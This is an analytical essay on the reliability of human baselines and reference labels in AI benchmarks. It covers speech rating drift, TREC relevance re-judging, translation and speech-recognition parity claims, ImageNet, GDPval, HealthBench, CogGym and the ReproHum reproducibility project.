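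Although nine years had passed, the better systems in the same test may explain the fall without any lasting change in listeners' standards. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) tested this effect in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They started with 187 systems and natural voices that listeners had rated together, then ran new tests with only the best half, quarter, eighth and so on. In the smallest test, with the top eleven, the lowest-rated system scored 1.28 points below its original rating. The original listeners were Japanese and the new ones were native English speakers, but a generally stricter audience can't explain the result, because some of the best systems scored slightly higher than before.

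*How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) reports the first of those ratings, which cover entries from nine past competitions and systems from a software toolkit. Within each group, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.91 or higher, although the typical difference between them was as large as 0.77 points. Rankings were much less stable among systems of similar quality. For the top eleven, the rank correlation between the original test and the smallest 2023 test was only 0.31. Pairs of systems often changed order unless the original test had shown a clear difference between them.

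The ADAPT research centre's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* summarises later work by Le Maguer, King and Harte and recommends a different test called MUSHRA, in which listeners compare several systems with a reference recording. But Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which MUSHRA scores also changed with the mix of other samples, even when the reference points stayed the same.

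The best evidence against drift comes from a Google study, *MOS vs. AB* (Camp, Kenter and colleagues, 2023), which repeated listening tests within about a year, using the same questions and recordings. Average scores differed by 0.015 points, with a margin of error of 0.021. Each test of absolute quality contained only one system, so listeners had no better system to compare it with. Any synthetic speech they had heard elsewhere that year made no measurable difference to the scores.

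This result fits poorly with a general rule that people's standards rise as technology improves. Speech may be a special case, because listeners judge how natural a voice sounds, and they have heard human voices all their lives. People have no such fixed reference for a good chatbot answer. Speech systems may also have improved too little in that year to affect anyone's standards, as Camp and colleagues expected when they chose the period.

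Camp and colleagues found that direct comparisons were more reliable than separate scores. The correlation between original and repeated results was 0.975 when listeners heard two systems side by side, and 0.835 when the researchers subtracted one system's separate score from the other's.

Standards can also become more lenient. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, found weak evidence of the same shift among scientists. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate a human-written research idea and six AI-generated ones, then repeated the exercise with the same human idea after a median of 23 days. The human idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time on a 0–10 scale, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12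 to 1.01, so the average may not have changed.

The two ratings from each scientist agreed only moderately, but the weight scientists gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

Zhang and colleagues tuned the AI system to the scientists' first-round ratings, and its ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round. Each scientist also rated the same human idea in both rounds. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted the change in that rating, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points. They conclude that the improvement didn't last, but the interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes a gain of 0.29. One repeated idea per scientist was too little to tell whether the system had improved or the scientists had become more generous.

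## Can answers written by earlier judges still grade newer systems?

People's standards for AI can shift from month to month, but reference answers don't change, so a 2026 system can be graded against the same labels as a 2019 one. This makes reference answers attractive for long comparisons, but it also preserves the opinions and gaps in knowledge of the people who wrote them. These matter little while systems are weak, but much more once systems reach the level at which competent people disagree.

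### Two judges who agree on 80% of items

Suppose two competent judges, A and B, each mark the same 100 documents as relevant or not relevant to a search, and they agree on 80. If a benchmark uses A's labels as the reference answers, B would score 80%.

Suppose two systems both match the judges on all 80 agreed documents. On the 20 disputed ones, the older system matches A ten times and the newer system fifteen times.

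| | Agreed documents matched | Disputed documents, sides with A | Score against A | Score against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge B | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Older system | 80 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Newer system | 80 | 15 | 95% | 85% |

The newer system has gained five points against A's labels and lost five against B's. Any answer on a disputed document matches only one judge, so no system can average more than 90% across the two. The newer system has moved closer to A's opinions, so the reported gain is spurious progress. A gain on documents the judges agree on, however, would raise its score with both.

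The example treats every dispute as a difference of opinion, but some disputes happen because one judge made a mistake. If each judge is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For this to equal 0.8, p must be about 0.89. A system that is always right would then score about 89% against A's labels, well above judge B's 80%.

A system can therefore deserve a higher score than the second judge, so the agreement rate is not a strict upper limit. But between 80% and 89%, a higher score could come from better judgment or from matching A more closely. Above 89%, a system can gain only by repeating A's mistakes or by luck.

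### A search collection judged twice

Search researchers have tested this on real labels from the TREC Deep Learning 2019 collection, which has 43 queries and about 8.8 million short passages. Its judges graded passages on four levels, from not relevant to perfectly relevant, and researchers have used those grades to score new search systems ever since.

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight academic search researchers rejudge part of the collection. Two worked on each query, without seeing the old grades. They covered every passage the original judges had found at least slightly relevant, plus a sample of the rest.

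When the researchers reduced the four grades to relevant or not relevant, the old and new judges agreed on only 45% to 48% of their judgments, depending on the group of queries. The new judges agreed with each other on 71% to 89%, perhaps partly because they shared a background and a set of instructions.

The paper's main agreement figure, which covers all four grades, is only 0.15. I would not rely on it, because the four values behind it are identical to those in the column for Cohen's kappa, a different statistic that corrects for chance agreement. One column was probably copied by mistake. The choice of passages also lowered agreement, because people agree more easily that a passage is irrelevant, and the new judges saw only a sample of the irrelevant ones.

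Much of the disagreement came from the queries, which were short and, unlike those in older TREC collections, had no description of what the searcher wanted. For "is cdg airport in main paris", one judge gave some credit to passages about the cost of getting to the airport, while the other wanted them to say at least where the airport is relative to Paris. For a query about speech disorders in cerebral palsy, one judge imagined a patient's sibling and the other imagined someone with medical knowledge. Both readings are valid, but a search system can't satisfy both equally well.

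The ranking of systems changed much less than the labels. Parry and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. When they ranked systems using only the new judges' labels, τ with the original ranking averaged 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order. A study published in 2000 found almost the same value for older news collections. Averaging over many queries cancels much of the disagreement, as long as the judges' preferences don't consistently favour one kind of system.

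That condition held least well for the newest systems. Those based on large language models, or trained to imitate them, changed rank more than the others under the new labels. Systems that used GPT-4o to reorder results from BM25, a traditional word-matching method, fell significantly in the ranking. Those that used it to reorder results from a neural search model were more stable.

Parry and colleagues suspect that years of work on one collection have fitted systems to the preferences of its original judges. This can happen even if nobody trains on the labels, because researchers keep the designs that score well and use the winning systems to train new ones. Each round favours whatever the original judges liked.

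The evidence for overfitting is mixed. Scores generally fell under the new labels, as we would expect from overfitting, but the new judges also tended to give lower grades, which could itself lower the scores. RankZephyr, a system trained to imitate the rankings of GPT models, often rose in the ranking. GPT-4o fell, but Parry and colleagues suggest this could instead be because such models are sensitive to the order in which they receive the passages.

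### When the best systems match the judges

Parry and colleagues then treated the new judges as if they were search systems. They sorted the passages by the new judges' grades and scored the resulting ranking against the old labels using nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are at the top of the first ten results.

The human rankings scored 0.76, 0.79 or 0.81, depending on whether the researchers used the lower, higher or average of the two judges' grades. The leading systems score 0.78 to 0.80. Because the margins of error are about 0.05 or more, researchers can no longer use the collection to distinguish the best systems from people, and further gains on it may not mean better search.

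Parry and colleagues propose 0.81 as a reasonable upper bound and suggest that a system scoring higher may be overfitted. That is a useful warning level but can't be a strict limit because, as the two-judge example shows, a system that avoids the mistakes of both old and new judges could score higher without being overfitted. The bound is also uncertain, since it comes from 43 queries and a small group of judges.

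People were still better at finding all the relevant passages. The first 100 results in the human rankings contained 75% to 86% of them, compared with about 67% for the best systems. The comparison favours people, because they sorted a prepared set of passages while the systems had to search millions. Even so, "human level" on this collection applies only to the top ten results.

### Documents that nobody judged

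Old labels are incomplete as well as open to disagreement. Nobody can read 8.8 million passages for every query, so TREC uses pooling. Judges read the top results from many systems, and the scoring treats every document outside that pool as irrelevant. A later system that finds a relevant document nobody has judged gets no credit for it. The missing labels can therefore hide progress, unlike fitting systems to the original judges, which exaggerates it.

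Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, checked how much this matters for TREC-8, a 1999 collection. It has 50 queries and about 525,000 documents, mostly news. The original judges read the top 100 results from each of 71 entries and made 86,830 judgments in all.

The researchers ran three neural systems and two traditional ones on the old queries. They combined the top 50 results from these systems with results from 52 entries from 1999 that had not contributed to the original pool. This produced 3,842 documents that nobody had judged. New judges read them all and found 158 relevant, or about 4%. No system had found more than 23 of these, fewer than one for every two queries.

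Adding the new judgments barely changed the ranking of 134 sets of results. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.993 on mean average precision and 0.999 on the share of relevant documents in the top ten. The best neural system moved from 52nd to 51st place. Rankings on single queries were less stable. On one query with few relevant documents, the same system rose 53 places, although its score there was still close to zero.

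The neural systems were fairly weak, however. They were trained on another collection and not tuned for this one, and two of the three did worse than a traditional baseline. Stronger systems might find more of the relevant documents that the original judges missed. Voorhees and colleagues think this is unlikely to change the ranking much, because a system would have to find many such documents and rank them above the relevant ones already known.

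The success of the earlier judgments also depended on how thoroughly the original judges had worked. Some of the 1999 entries came from people who searched by hand. These entries alone had contributed 1,131 relevant documents. When Voorhees and colleagues removed those documents and built a new pool from automatic systems, including the newer neural ones, the new pool recovered fewer than 100 of them.

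Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, warned that collections built only from traditional systems could be unfair to neural ones. They were concerned with shallow pools, in which judges read perhaps the top ten results from each system. Voorhees and colleagues see no contradiction with their own findings because TREC-8 has unusually deep pools, and they limit their conclusion to TREC-8 and similar collections. Newer collections are not necessarily safer. According to Parry and colleagues, the US standards institute that runs TREC discourages use of the 2021 Deep Learning collection, which has far more documents and too few judgments.

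The new judges in the TREC-8 study read the old labels first so that they could apply similar standards, so the study doesn't show how much judges disagree when they work independently. The new judges of the 2019 collection could not see the old grades. Old labels can cover enough documents and still reflect one person's view of what is relevant.

### The dispute over human parity in translation

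The same problem is easier to see in translation, because two good translators rarely choose the same words. In March 2018, a group at Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of the machine's translations and their ratings of human ones.

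This definition makes parity easier to reach in a small or noisy test, so a finding of parity is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. Suppose raters really prefer the human translations by two points on a 100-point scale. If the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, the 95% margin is about three points, and the result will usually be "parity". Four times as many independent ratings would cut the standard error to 0.75 points, and the same two-point gap would usually be significant.

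Two groups re-tested the claim within months. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral and colleagues (2018) checked which language the test sentences were originally written in. Some were English sentences that translators had put into Chinese before the system translated them back. The machine got higher ratings on these, probably because translated text tends to be simpler. On text originally written in Chinese, human translations were rated significantly better, both in the new ratings and in Microsoft's own. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between human and machine.

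The other group, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, objected that raters had judged sentences one at a time. They argued for judging whole documents, the trade publication Slator reported. A rater who sees a single sentence can't notice that the system has translated the same name in two ways. In their experiment, raters preferred the human translation more strongly when reading whole documents than when reading isolated sentences.

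The re-tests kept the machine's task the same but changed the raters, the context and the mix of sentences, and a gap appeared that the original test had missed. The original conditions had made the human baseline too low. The systems tested are long obsolete, so these results can't establish how today's translation models compare with people.

The quality of the human translations matters too. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli et al., 2020) cites the 2018 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, where an English-to-Czech system scored significantly above the human reference translation. But raters had also complained about badly formed references, and the organisers warned against reading the result as human parity.

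At WMT 2019, raters in the German-to-English test judged each translation partly by comparing it with a reference translation, so the human translation competing with the systems had to come from a second translator. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) suggests that this second translation lost marks for differing from the reference, which could have helped the best system reach parity. A judge graded against an earlier judge's answers could lose marks in the same way.

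### Programs that grade translations

Translation researchers now do much of their grading with automatic metrics, programs that score translations. They test a metric by checking how well its scores agree with people's. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked how well people do on the same test. They took seven sets of translations that several groups of raters had scored, used one group's ratings as the reference, and ranked the other groups alongside the metrics. No rater belonged to more than one group, because raters' agreement with their own ratings would have raised the human groups' results.

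The reference ratings came from MQM, a detailed method in which experienced raters mark and classify each error. The table shows how accurately the best human group and the best metric in the paper's main results reproduced the reference ranking of translation systems.

| Test set | Best human group | Best metric | Statistically ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, English–German | 96.5 | 86.8 | people |
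| 2020, Chinese–English | 92.1 | 72.6 | people |
| 2022, English–German | 94.5 | 94.9 | neither |
| 2022, English–Chinese | 87.2 | 87.7 | neither |
| 2023, English–German | 93.5 | 94.5 | neither |
| 2023, Chinese–English | 95.5 | 93.2 | neither |
| 2024, English–Spanish | 80.1 | 86.1 | metric |

The rows don't form a trend line, because the texts, raters and metrics differ from year to year. In 2024 the only human group used a quicker rating method than the reference raters, which put it at a disadvantage. But people had no clear lead in any of these tests from 2022 on.

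Proietti and colleagues don't conclude that the metrics grade as well as people. A program that judged only fluency ranked level with a group of human evaluators, so some of the test translations may be too similar in quality to reveal differences between evaluators. The 2023 English–German set also has only 145 source passages. People ranked much lower on the researchers' other measure, which compares translations of the same passage, but that measure tends to favour evaluators that give finely graded scores, and people usually give whole numbers or a few fixed levels.

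Proietti and colleagues also ask whether a metric that outranks people judges better or just matches the reference raters more closely. They cite a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement after its developers fitted it to those raters. But the general result held when they used other human groups as the reference, so the metrics weren't merely copying one group. The metrics could still have learned habits that all the groups share, such as the conventions of MQM.

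Harder texts and better ratings might restore a measurable gap. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) stresses the need for annotations by skilled linguists. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025* describes a cheaper approach, in which a second rater reviews and corrects existing error marks. Google's researchers report better annotations at less than double the cost. The corrected marks may be more accurate, but the first rater's marks are likely to influence the second rater, so agreement between the two would be a poor estimate of how often independent raters agree.

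### GDPval's human work products

Newer benchmarks compare AI output with whole pieces of professional work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced a finished piece of work for each. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared that work with an AI system's without being told which was which.

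OpenAI has not said when the professionals did their work. It must predate the benchmark's launch, which Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) dates to 25 September 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues chose the industries using economic data for the second quarter of 2024, so the professionals probably produced their submissions between then and the launch. The professionals based the tasks on work from their own careers, and some of that work may be older.

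There is no sign that OpenAI has updated the human work in *GDPval*. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human work in 47.6% of comparisons. The 2026 conference poster reports a top result of about 74%. Neither the poster nor the conference version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues mentions new human submissions, so the newer models appear to have been compared with the same human work. That is a reasonable way to track AI progress, but it can't show how AI compares with professionals today, who may have better tools.

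GDPval's graders compare a model's work directly with a human's, so the model can beat the human version. This avoids the main weakness of an answer key, which is that a model loses marks for differing from it. Disagreement between graders still limits what the results can show. Two experts who graded the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half agreement when one chose a tie and the other chose a winner.

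Suppose there are no ties and each grader independently picks the truly better work with the same probability. Graders who agree 71% of the time would then each be right about 82% of the time. A model that did better work on every task would win only about 82% of comparisons, and one that did worse work on every task would win about 18%. Disagreement between graders pulls results towards 50%, which makes large differences in either direction look smaller.

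The real limits are looser than those in the example, because graders agree more when one piece of work is obviously worse. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, below the example's 18%. But graders often disagreed when the work was closer in quality. When other experts regraded tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's work in about 23% of their ratings.

The poster's 50% line for parity is also slightly too low, because the reported percentages count ties as successes for the model. If two equally good professionals tied in 10% of comparisons, each would win 45% and therefore "match or beat" the other 55% of the time. A model that scores just above 50% could still be slightly worse than people. Ties could explain a 74% result only if they made up almost half the comparisons.

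The human side had some advantages too. The person who wrote each task also did the reference work, and so knew exactly what the instructions meant. Writers also revised their tasks through several rounds of reviewer feedback before any model tried them. A second professional who received only the instructions might lose to the reference work in most comparisons. OpenAI could measure this by collecting a second human submission for each task and entering it in the same blind comparisons.

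Patwardhan and colleagues suggest another way to renew the test, which is to eventually replace the human work with work by stronger models as the standard. This would keep the test useful for comparing models, since a win rate close to 100% leaves little room to show improvement. But the new win rates would no longer compare models with people, and they should not be plotted with the earlier results unless some systems had been tested against both standards.

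### Physicians who edited AI answers

In OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how well AI answers health questions in conversation, some physicians wrote answers without help and others tried to improve answers written by AI models. The second group's results show whether physicians can still raise the score of a model's answer.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians improved the answers of models from September 2024, while physicians without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from the models o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored physicians. OpenAI also found that physicians given the newer models' answers no longer improved them. National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025) gives a similar account of the unaided physicians and the older models.

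The change between the two rounds is useful evidence because the physicians edited answers from both generations of models. In about seven months, their edits went from raising the score to making no measurable difference. This is consistent with real improvement in the models, but it could also mean that the newer answers already satisfied most of what the scoring could detect, so physicians' corrections did not raise the score.

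The scoring uses about 48,000 medically based criteria, and GPT-4.1 decides which ones an answer meets. According to The Decoder, its decisions agreed with physicians' about as often as physicians agreed with each other. This is good evidence that it can grade in place of a typical physician, but it may still favour some kinds of answer over others. GPT-4.1 was one of the models under test, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to favour their own responses.

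The score for unaided physicians probably understates what they know. Most physicians do not normally write complete chat replies as part of their work, and the scoring may favour longer answers, as on the patient-management cases given to o1-preview. The physicians who edited AI answers are a better comparison on this point because they started with a full-length reply.

OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, a harder test of clinical work that covers consultations, documentation and medical research. OpenAI again reports a lead over physicians, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. To check the earlier editing result directly, other physicians could compare the edited and unedited answers side by side without being told which is which. If they preferred the edited versions, the physicians who edited them had still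 been adding something that the 48,000 criteria did not capture.

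## Do people tested again give the same baseline?

The most direct way to check a human baseline is to test people again, but few researchers do this. In speech recognition, two teams measured people on the same recordings within months of each other and disagreed about whether AI had reached human level.

### Two human error rates for the same telephone calls

In 2000 the US standards institute NIST built a transcription test from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers, and CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript adds, omits or gets wrong, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. Overestimating the human error rate makes the human baseline too easy to beat and exaggerates AI progress.

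For years, papers put the human error rate for transcribing conversational phone calls at 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that figure to a "personal communication" and measured human error themselves. Their employer, Microsoft, already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week it added the test recordings without comment. One transcriber typed out each segment and a second corrected it. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% on Switchboard (about 21 fewer errors in 21,400 words) and 11.0% on CallHome, and the paper announced human parity.

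Researchers at IBM thought the 5.9% human error rate looked high and commissioned their own measurement. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports results for three transcribers, before and after a senior colleague checked their work.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
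| IBM's transcriber 2 | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3 | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Average of the three | 5.7%, 5.3% | 7.9%, 7.4% |
| Microsoft's transcribers, after checking | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM used the best checked results, 5.1% and 6.8%, as its measure of human performance. By that standard, neither company's system had reached parity. Saon and colleagues thought parity was attainable on Switchboard but called it "a distant dream" for CallHome.

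On Switchboard, whether the systems match humans depends on which human result is used. The 5.1% error rate comes from the best of three transcribers, chosen by their scores on the test itself. Before their transcripts were checked, the three averaged 5.7%, almost the same as Microsoft's system and slightly worse than IBM's. On CallHome the choice hardly matters, because even the weakest of IBM's transcribers made far fewer errors than either system.

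Stolcke and Droppo (2017) replied for the Microsoft team in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, pointing out that IBM's transcription company knew about the experiment, picked transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. In total, its staff listened to the recordings roughly 12 to 18 times. They also heard whole conversations, whereas Microsoft's transcribers got the same isolated segments as the system. Hearing whole conversations probably helped most on CallHome, where friends talk about people and events that strangers have to work out from context.

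Stolcke and Droppo wanted to measure ordinary professional transcription, and they noted that more transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would probably beat IBM's figure too. They called the human benchmark "a moving target". That is fair, but it weakens the original announcement, because a system that matches routine commercial work on isolated segments has not necessarily matched what a careful person can do with the whole call.

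Of the 40 Switchboard test speakers, 36 also appear in the systems' training data, which could have made the test too easy for AI. Microsoft's system did have a higher error rate on the four unfamiliar speakers, 7.5% against 5.9%. But people who transcribed the same recordings, and had not trained on any of the speakers, showed the same pattern, with 7.7% against 6.0%. The four speakers were probably harder to understand, although four is a very small sample.

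Part of the human error rate comes from the reference transcripts. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) found that two human transcriptions of Switchboard calls differed in about 5% of words. If one of them is used as the reference, a transcriber could have an error rate of around 5% just by hearing the calls the way the other transcriber did.

Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist correct the reference transcripts and then tested four human transcription services. Error rates ranged from 4.33% to 12.95%. The lowest and highest rates came from the same company, whose "verbatim" service cost $2.75 a minute and made the fewest errors, while its "first draft" service cost $0.79 a minute and made the most. About 97% of the words in each of these two transcripts were correct, so most of the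 difference came from words that the cheaper service left out. The cheaper transcript also had no speaker labels, which made its scoring less precise.

The best system, from IBM, had an error rate of 2.3%. This is much better evidence of a lead over people than the 2016 comparison, especially as the linguist could consult the human services' transcripts but not the systems'. However, the system had the advantage of receiving the recordings already cut into utterances. The corrections and new scoring rules alone had also lowered its error rate from 4.63% to 2.3%, so comparing the new figure with IBM's old human figure of 5.1% would greatly exaggerate the lead.

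### ImageNet's one careful annotator

In the ImageNet challenge, a system gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories is the label for a photograph. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that one person labelled 1,500 images with an error rate of 5.1% and that a second person had an error rate of 12.0%. The 5.1% figure became the standard for human performance.

The choice of images alone gives the 5.1% human error rate a standard error of about 0.6 points (√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500)). When a Microsoft team announced in 2015 that its system had surpassed human-level performance with an error rate of 4.94%, the lead was 0.16 points, less than a third of that standard error. The choice of person mattered even more. The best system of 2013 already had an error rate below 12%, so with the second annotator as the standard, AI would have passed people about two years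 earlier.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year on a more thorough test with five trained people, who first went through 40,000 images and recorded every label that applied. The original answer key allows only one label per image, but *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) notes that roughly 20% of the images in the re-annotated set have more than one valid label. Allowing five guesses had reduced this problem but not removed it.

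Only the latest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people, which moves the date of parity with a well-trained person from 2015 to about 2020. On the 590 categories of objects, which exclude living things, people were still 4% more accurate than the best model. Shankar and colleagues used a different scoring rule, so their result doesn't prove that the 5.1% baseline was wrong. The people they tested had also helped write the new labels, which may have given them an advantage.

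The re-test also included a newer set of images, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had built by following the original procedure. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that models were 11% to 14% less accurate on this second test set. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* reports that people did equally well on both sets, while every model did worse on the new one. Since the new images were no harder for people, the models' old scores had overstated how well they would do on fresh photographs.

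### Fifteen psychology experiments, run again

In Switchboard and ImageNet, people's answers are scored against correct ones, but in many psychology experiments people's answers are themselves the standard, for example when participants rate how much blame someone deserves. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, collected 258 such experiments from 100 published papers and compared 50 AI models with the original participants. They then reran 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 new participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies.

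Their measure of agreement is R², the square of the correlation between two sets of average answers:

R² = cov(x, y)² / (var(x) × var(y)).

Here x might be the old participants' average answer to each question and y the new participants' average. R² is 1 if the points fall exactly on a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Across the 15 experiments, the new participants' averages matched the old ones with a mean R² of 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, matched the old averages with a mean R² of 0.62.

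| Format | Experiments | New participants | R², new people with old | R², Gemini with old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5 | 155 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Images | 5 | 207 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Video | 5 | 159 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| All | 15 | 521 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Gemini's distance from people is probably real and not a result of bad data or errors in converting the experiments. The mean gap of 0.22 supports them, since the spread across the 15 experiments gives it a 95% interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.36.

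The result is weaker evidence about any particular experiment. Agreement between the new and original participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, and the lowest value came from the re-run with the most participants, so a small new sample is not the obvious explanation. The other 243 experiments still depend on their original data. If a tenth of the 258 had unreliable data, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about 20% of the time. CogGym's procedure also excludes experiments that prove unreliable, so the average would be too high if any re-runs had been dropped for that reason.

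In three of the 15 experiments, Gemini matched the old averages better than the new participants did. Most of the re-runs had about 30 participants, so their averages vary by chance, while Gemini's answers vary much less from run to run. A model with steady answers can therefore come closer to an old average than a new group of people does, even if people's opinions haven't changed.

Split-half reliability shows how much chance variation to expect. Researchers randomly divide the original participants into two halves and correlate the halves' average answers. Since each half has only half the people, they adjust the correlation r upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula:

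r_full = 2r / (1 + r).

If the halves correlate at 0.90, the estimate for the full group is 0.95, and squaring it gives an R² of 0.90. Wu and colleagues repeated the split 100 times per experiment and got average R² values of 0.93 for text, 0.95 for images and 0.92 for video.

These values are higher than the 0.84 from the re-runs, but that doesn't prove people had changed. The split-half figures come from a larger set of experiments, and the new groups may have been smaller than the original ones. If people haven't changed, the expected R² between two groups is roughly the product of their reliabilities (r_full for each group). An old group with a reliability of 0.96 and a new one with 0.87 would give about 0.84.

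Split-half reliability can't reveal a change over time, because both halves took the same test in the same period. R² can also miss a change, because it isn't affected when every rating shifts by the same amount. Suppose participants once gave three cases average blame ratings of 20, 50 and 80, and new participants give them 10, 40 and 70. R² is 1, although every rating has fallen by ten points. CogGym's re-runs therefore support the old data as a record of which cases people rate higher or lower, but they can't confirm a baseline that depends on the level of the ratings.

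### How many human evaluations can anyone repeat?

Researchers in language technology often have people rate the output of their systems. The ReproHum project set out to learn how reproducible such ratings are. It planned more than 50 coordinated re-runs, according to the *ReproHum* page of the research centre CiTIUS. The project had trouble finding studies to repeat.

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, began with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022. They removed papers without a new human evaluation and those that would have needed doctors, long-term follow-up or more than about $2,000 in payments to raters, which left 116. Fewer than 5% of these gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the work. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers, and the kind of participants in 37.

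The team then wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers. It received replies about 45 papers and enough information to continue with 20. Among those who replied, the most common obstacle was that the author had left a post, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. Some company researchers couldn't share details for business reasons.

From the papers that remained, Belz and colleagues chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five of them. A companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), mentions reporting mistakes, script errors and manual interference while experiments were running. Belz, Thomson and colleagues also checked 20 more randomly chosen papers, and again only 5% gave enough public information.

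A study that nobody can repeat may still be right, but anyone who reuses its ratings as a human baseline has to take them on trust. The flaws in five of the six experiments are a reason not to. Because of these flaws, ReproHum changed its plan, and its researchers corrected and standardised each experiment before having two laboratories run it.

### How closely the re-runs agreed

In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) pool results for 26 measures from three years of re-runs. They report a coefficient of variation, which is the spread of the repeated scores as a percentage of their mean, corrected for the small number of repeats. For one original and one re-run, this is almost exactly the difference between the two scores divided by their mean, after the scores are shifted so that their scale starts at zero.

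The researchers call a value up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. By that rule, 8 of the 26 measures were good, 13 medium and 5 poor. The best result, 1.08, came from an experiment where people chose the best and worst of four summaries. The worst, 149.72, came from an experiment where people counted redundancies in a text.

Two of the re-runs included text written by people, so they show directly what can happen to a human baseline. In the first, raters scored the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5.

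| Source of the questions and answers | Original rating | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.95 | 4.38 |
| The new system | 4.71 | 3.85 |
| An older system | 4.08 | 3.14 |

The order is the same, but every rating fell, including the one for human writing. If the second group of raters had also judged a newer system and given it 4.5, it would have beaten the human text in their ratings. But a researcher who compared it with the original human rating of 4.95 would have reported it as well below human level and missed the progress, because the old baseline was too high.

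In the second re-run, no AI system scored above people, though three had in the original study. Raters scored how well a rewritten sentence kept the meaning of the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. The human rewrites got 85.3 in the original study and 74.8 in the re-run. One system fell from first place, at 90.3, to last, at 45.8. Only 6 of the 15 pairs of entries stayed in the same order, slightly fewer than expected by chance. With six raters in each study, it isn't clear which result is closer to the truth.

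Even two re-runs of the same study can disagree. Two laboratories repeated a study in which raters compared two summarising systems, and only one reached the original conclusion about which was better. Belz and colleagues had language models rate the same texts to see which group of people their ratings matched. This may help rank old systems, but it would be a poor way to choose a human baseline, because AI ratings would then determine which people AI is compared with.

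Experiments with more raters and fewer possible answers tended to be more reproducible. Relative judgments were also more reproducible than separate ratings, with an average coefficient of 16.4 against 23.1. This is in line with the listening tests, in which direct comparisons repeated better than separate scores. But nobody assigned these features at random, and the experiments also differed in subject and difficulty.

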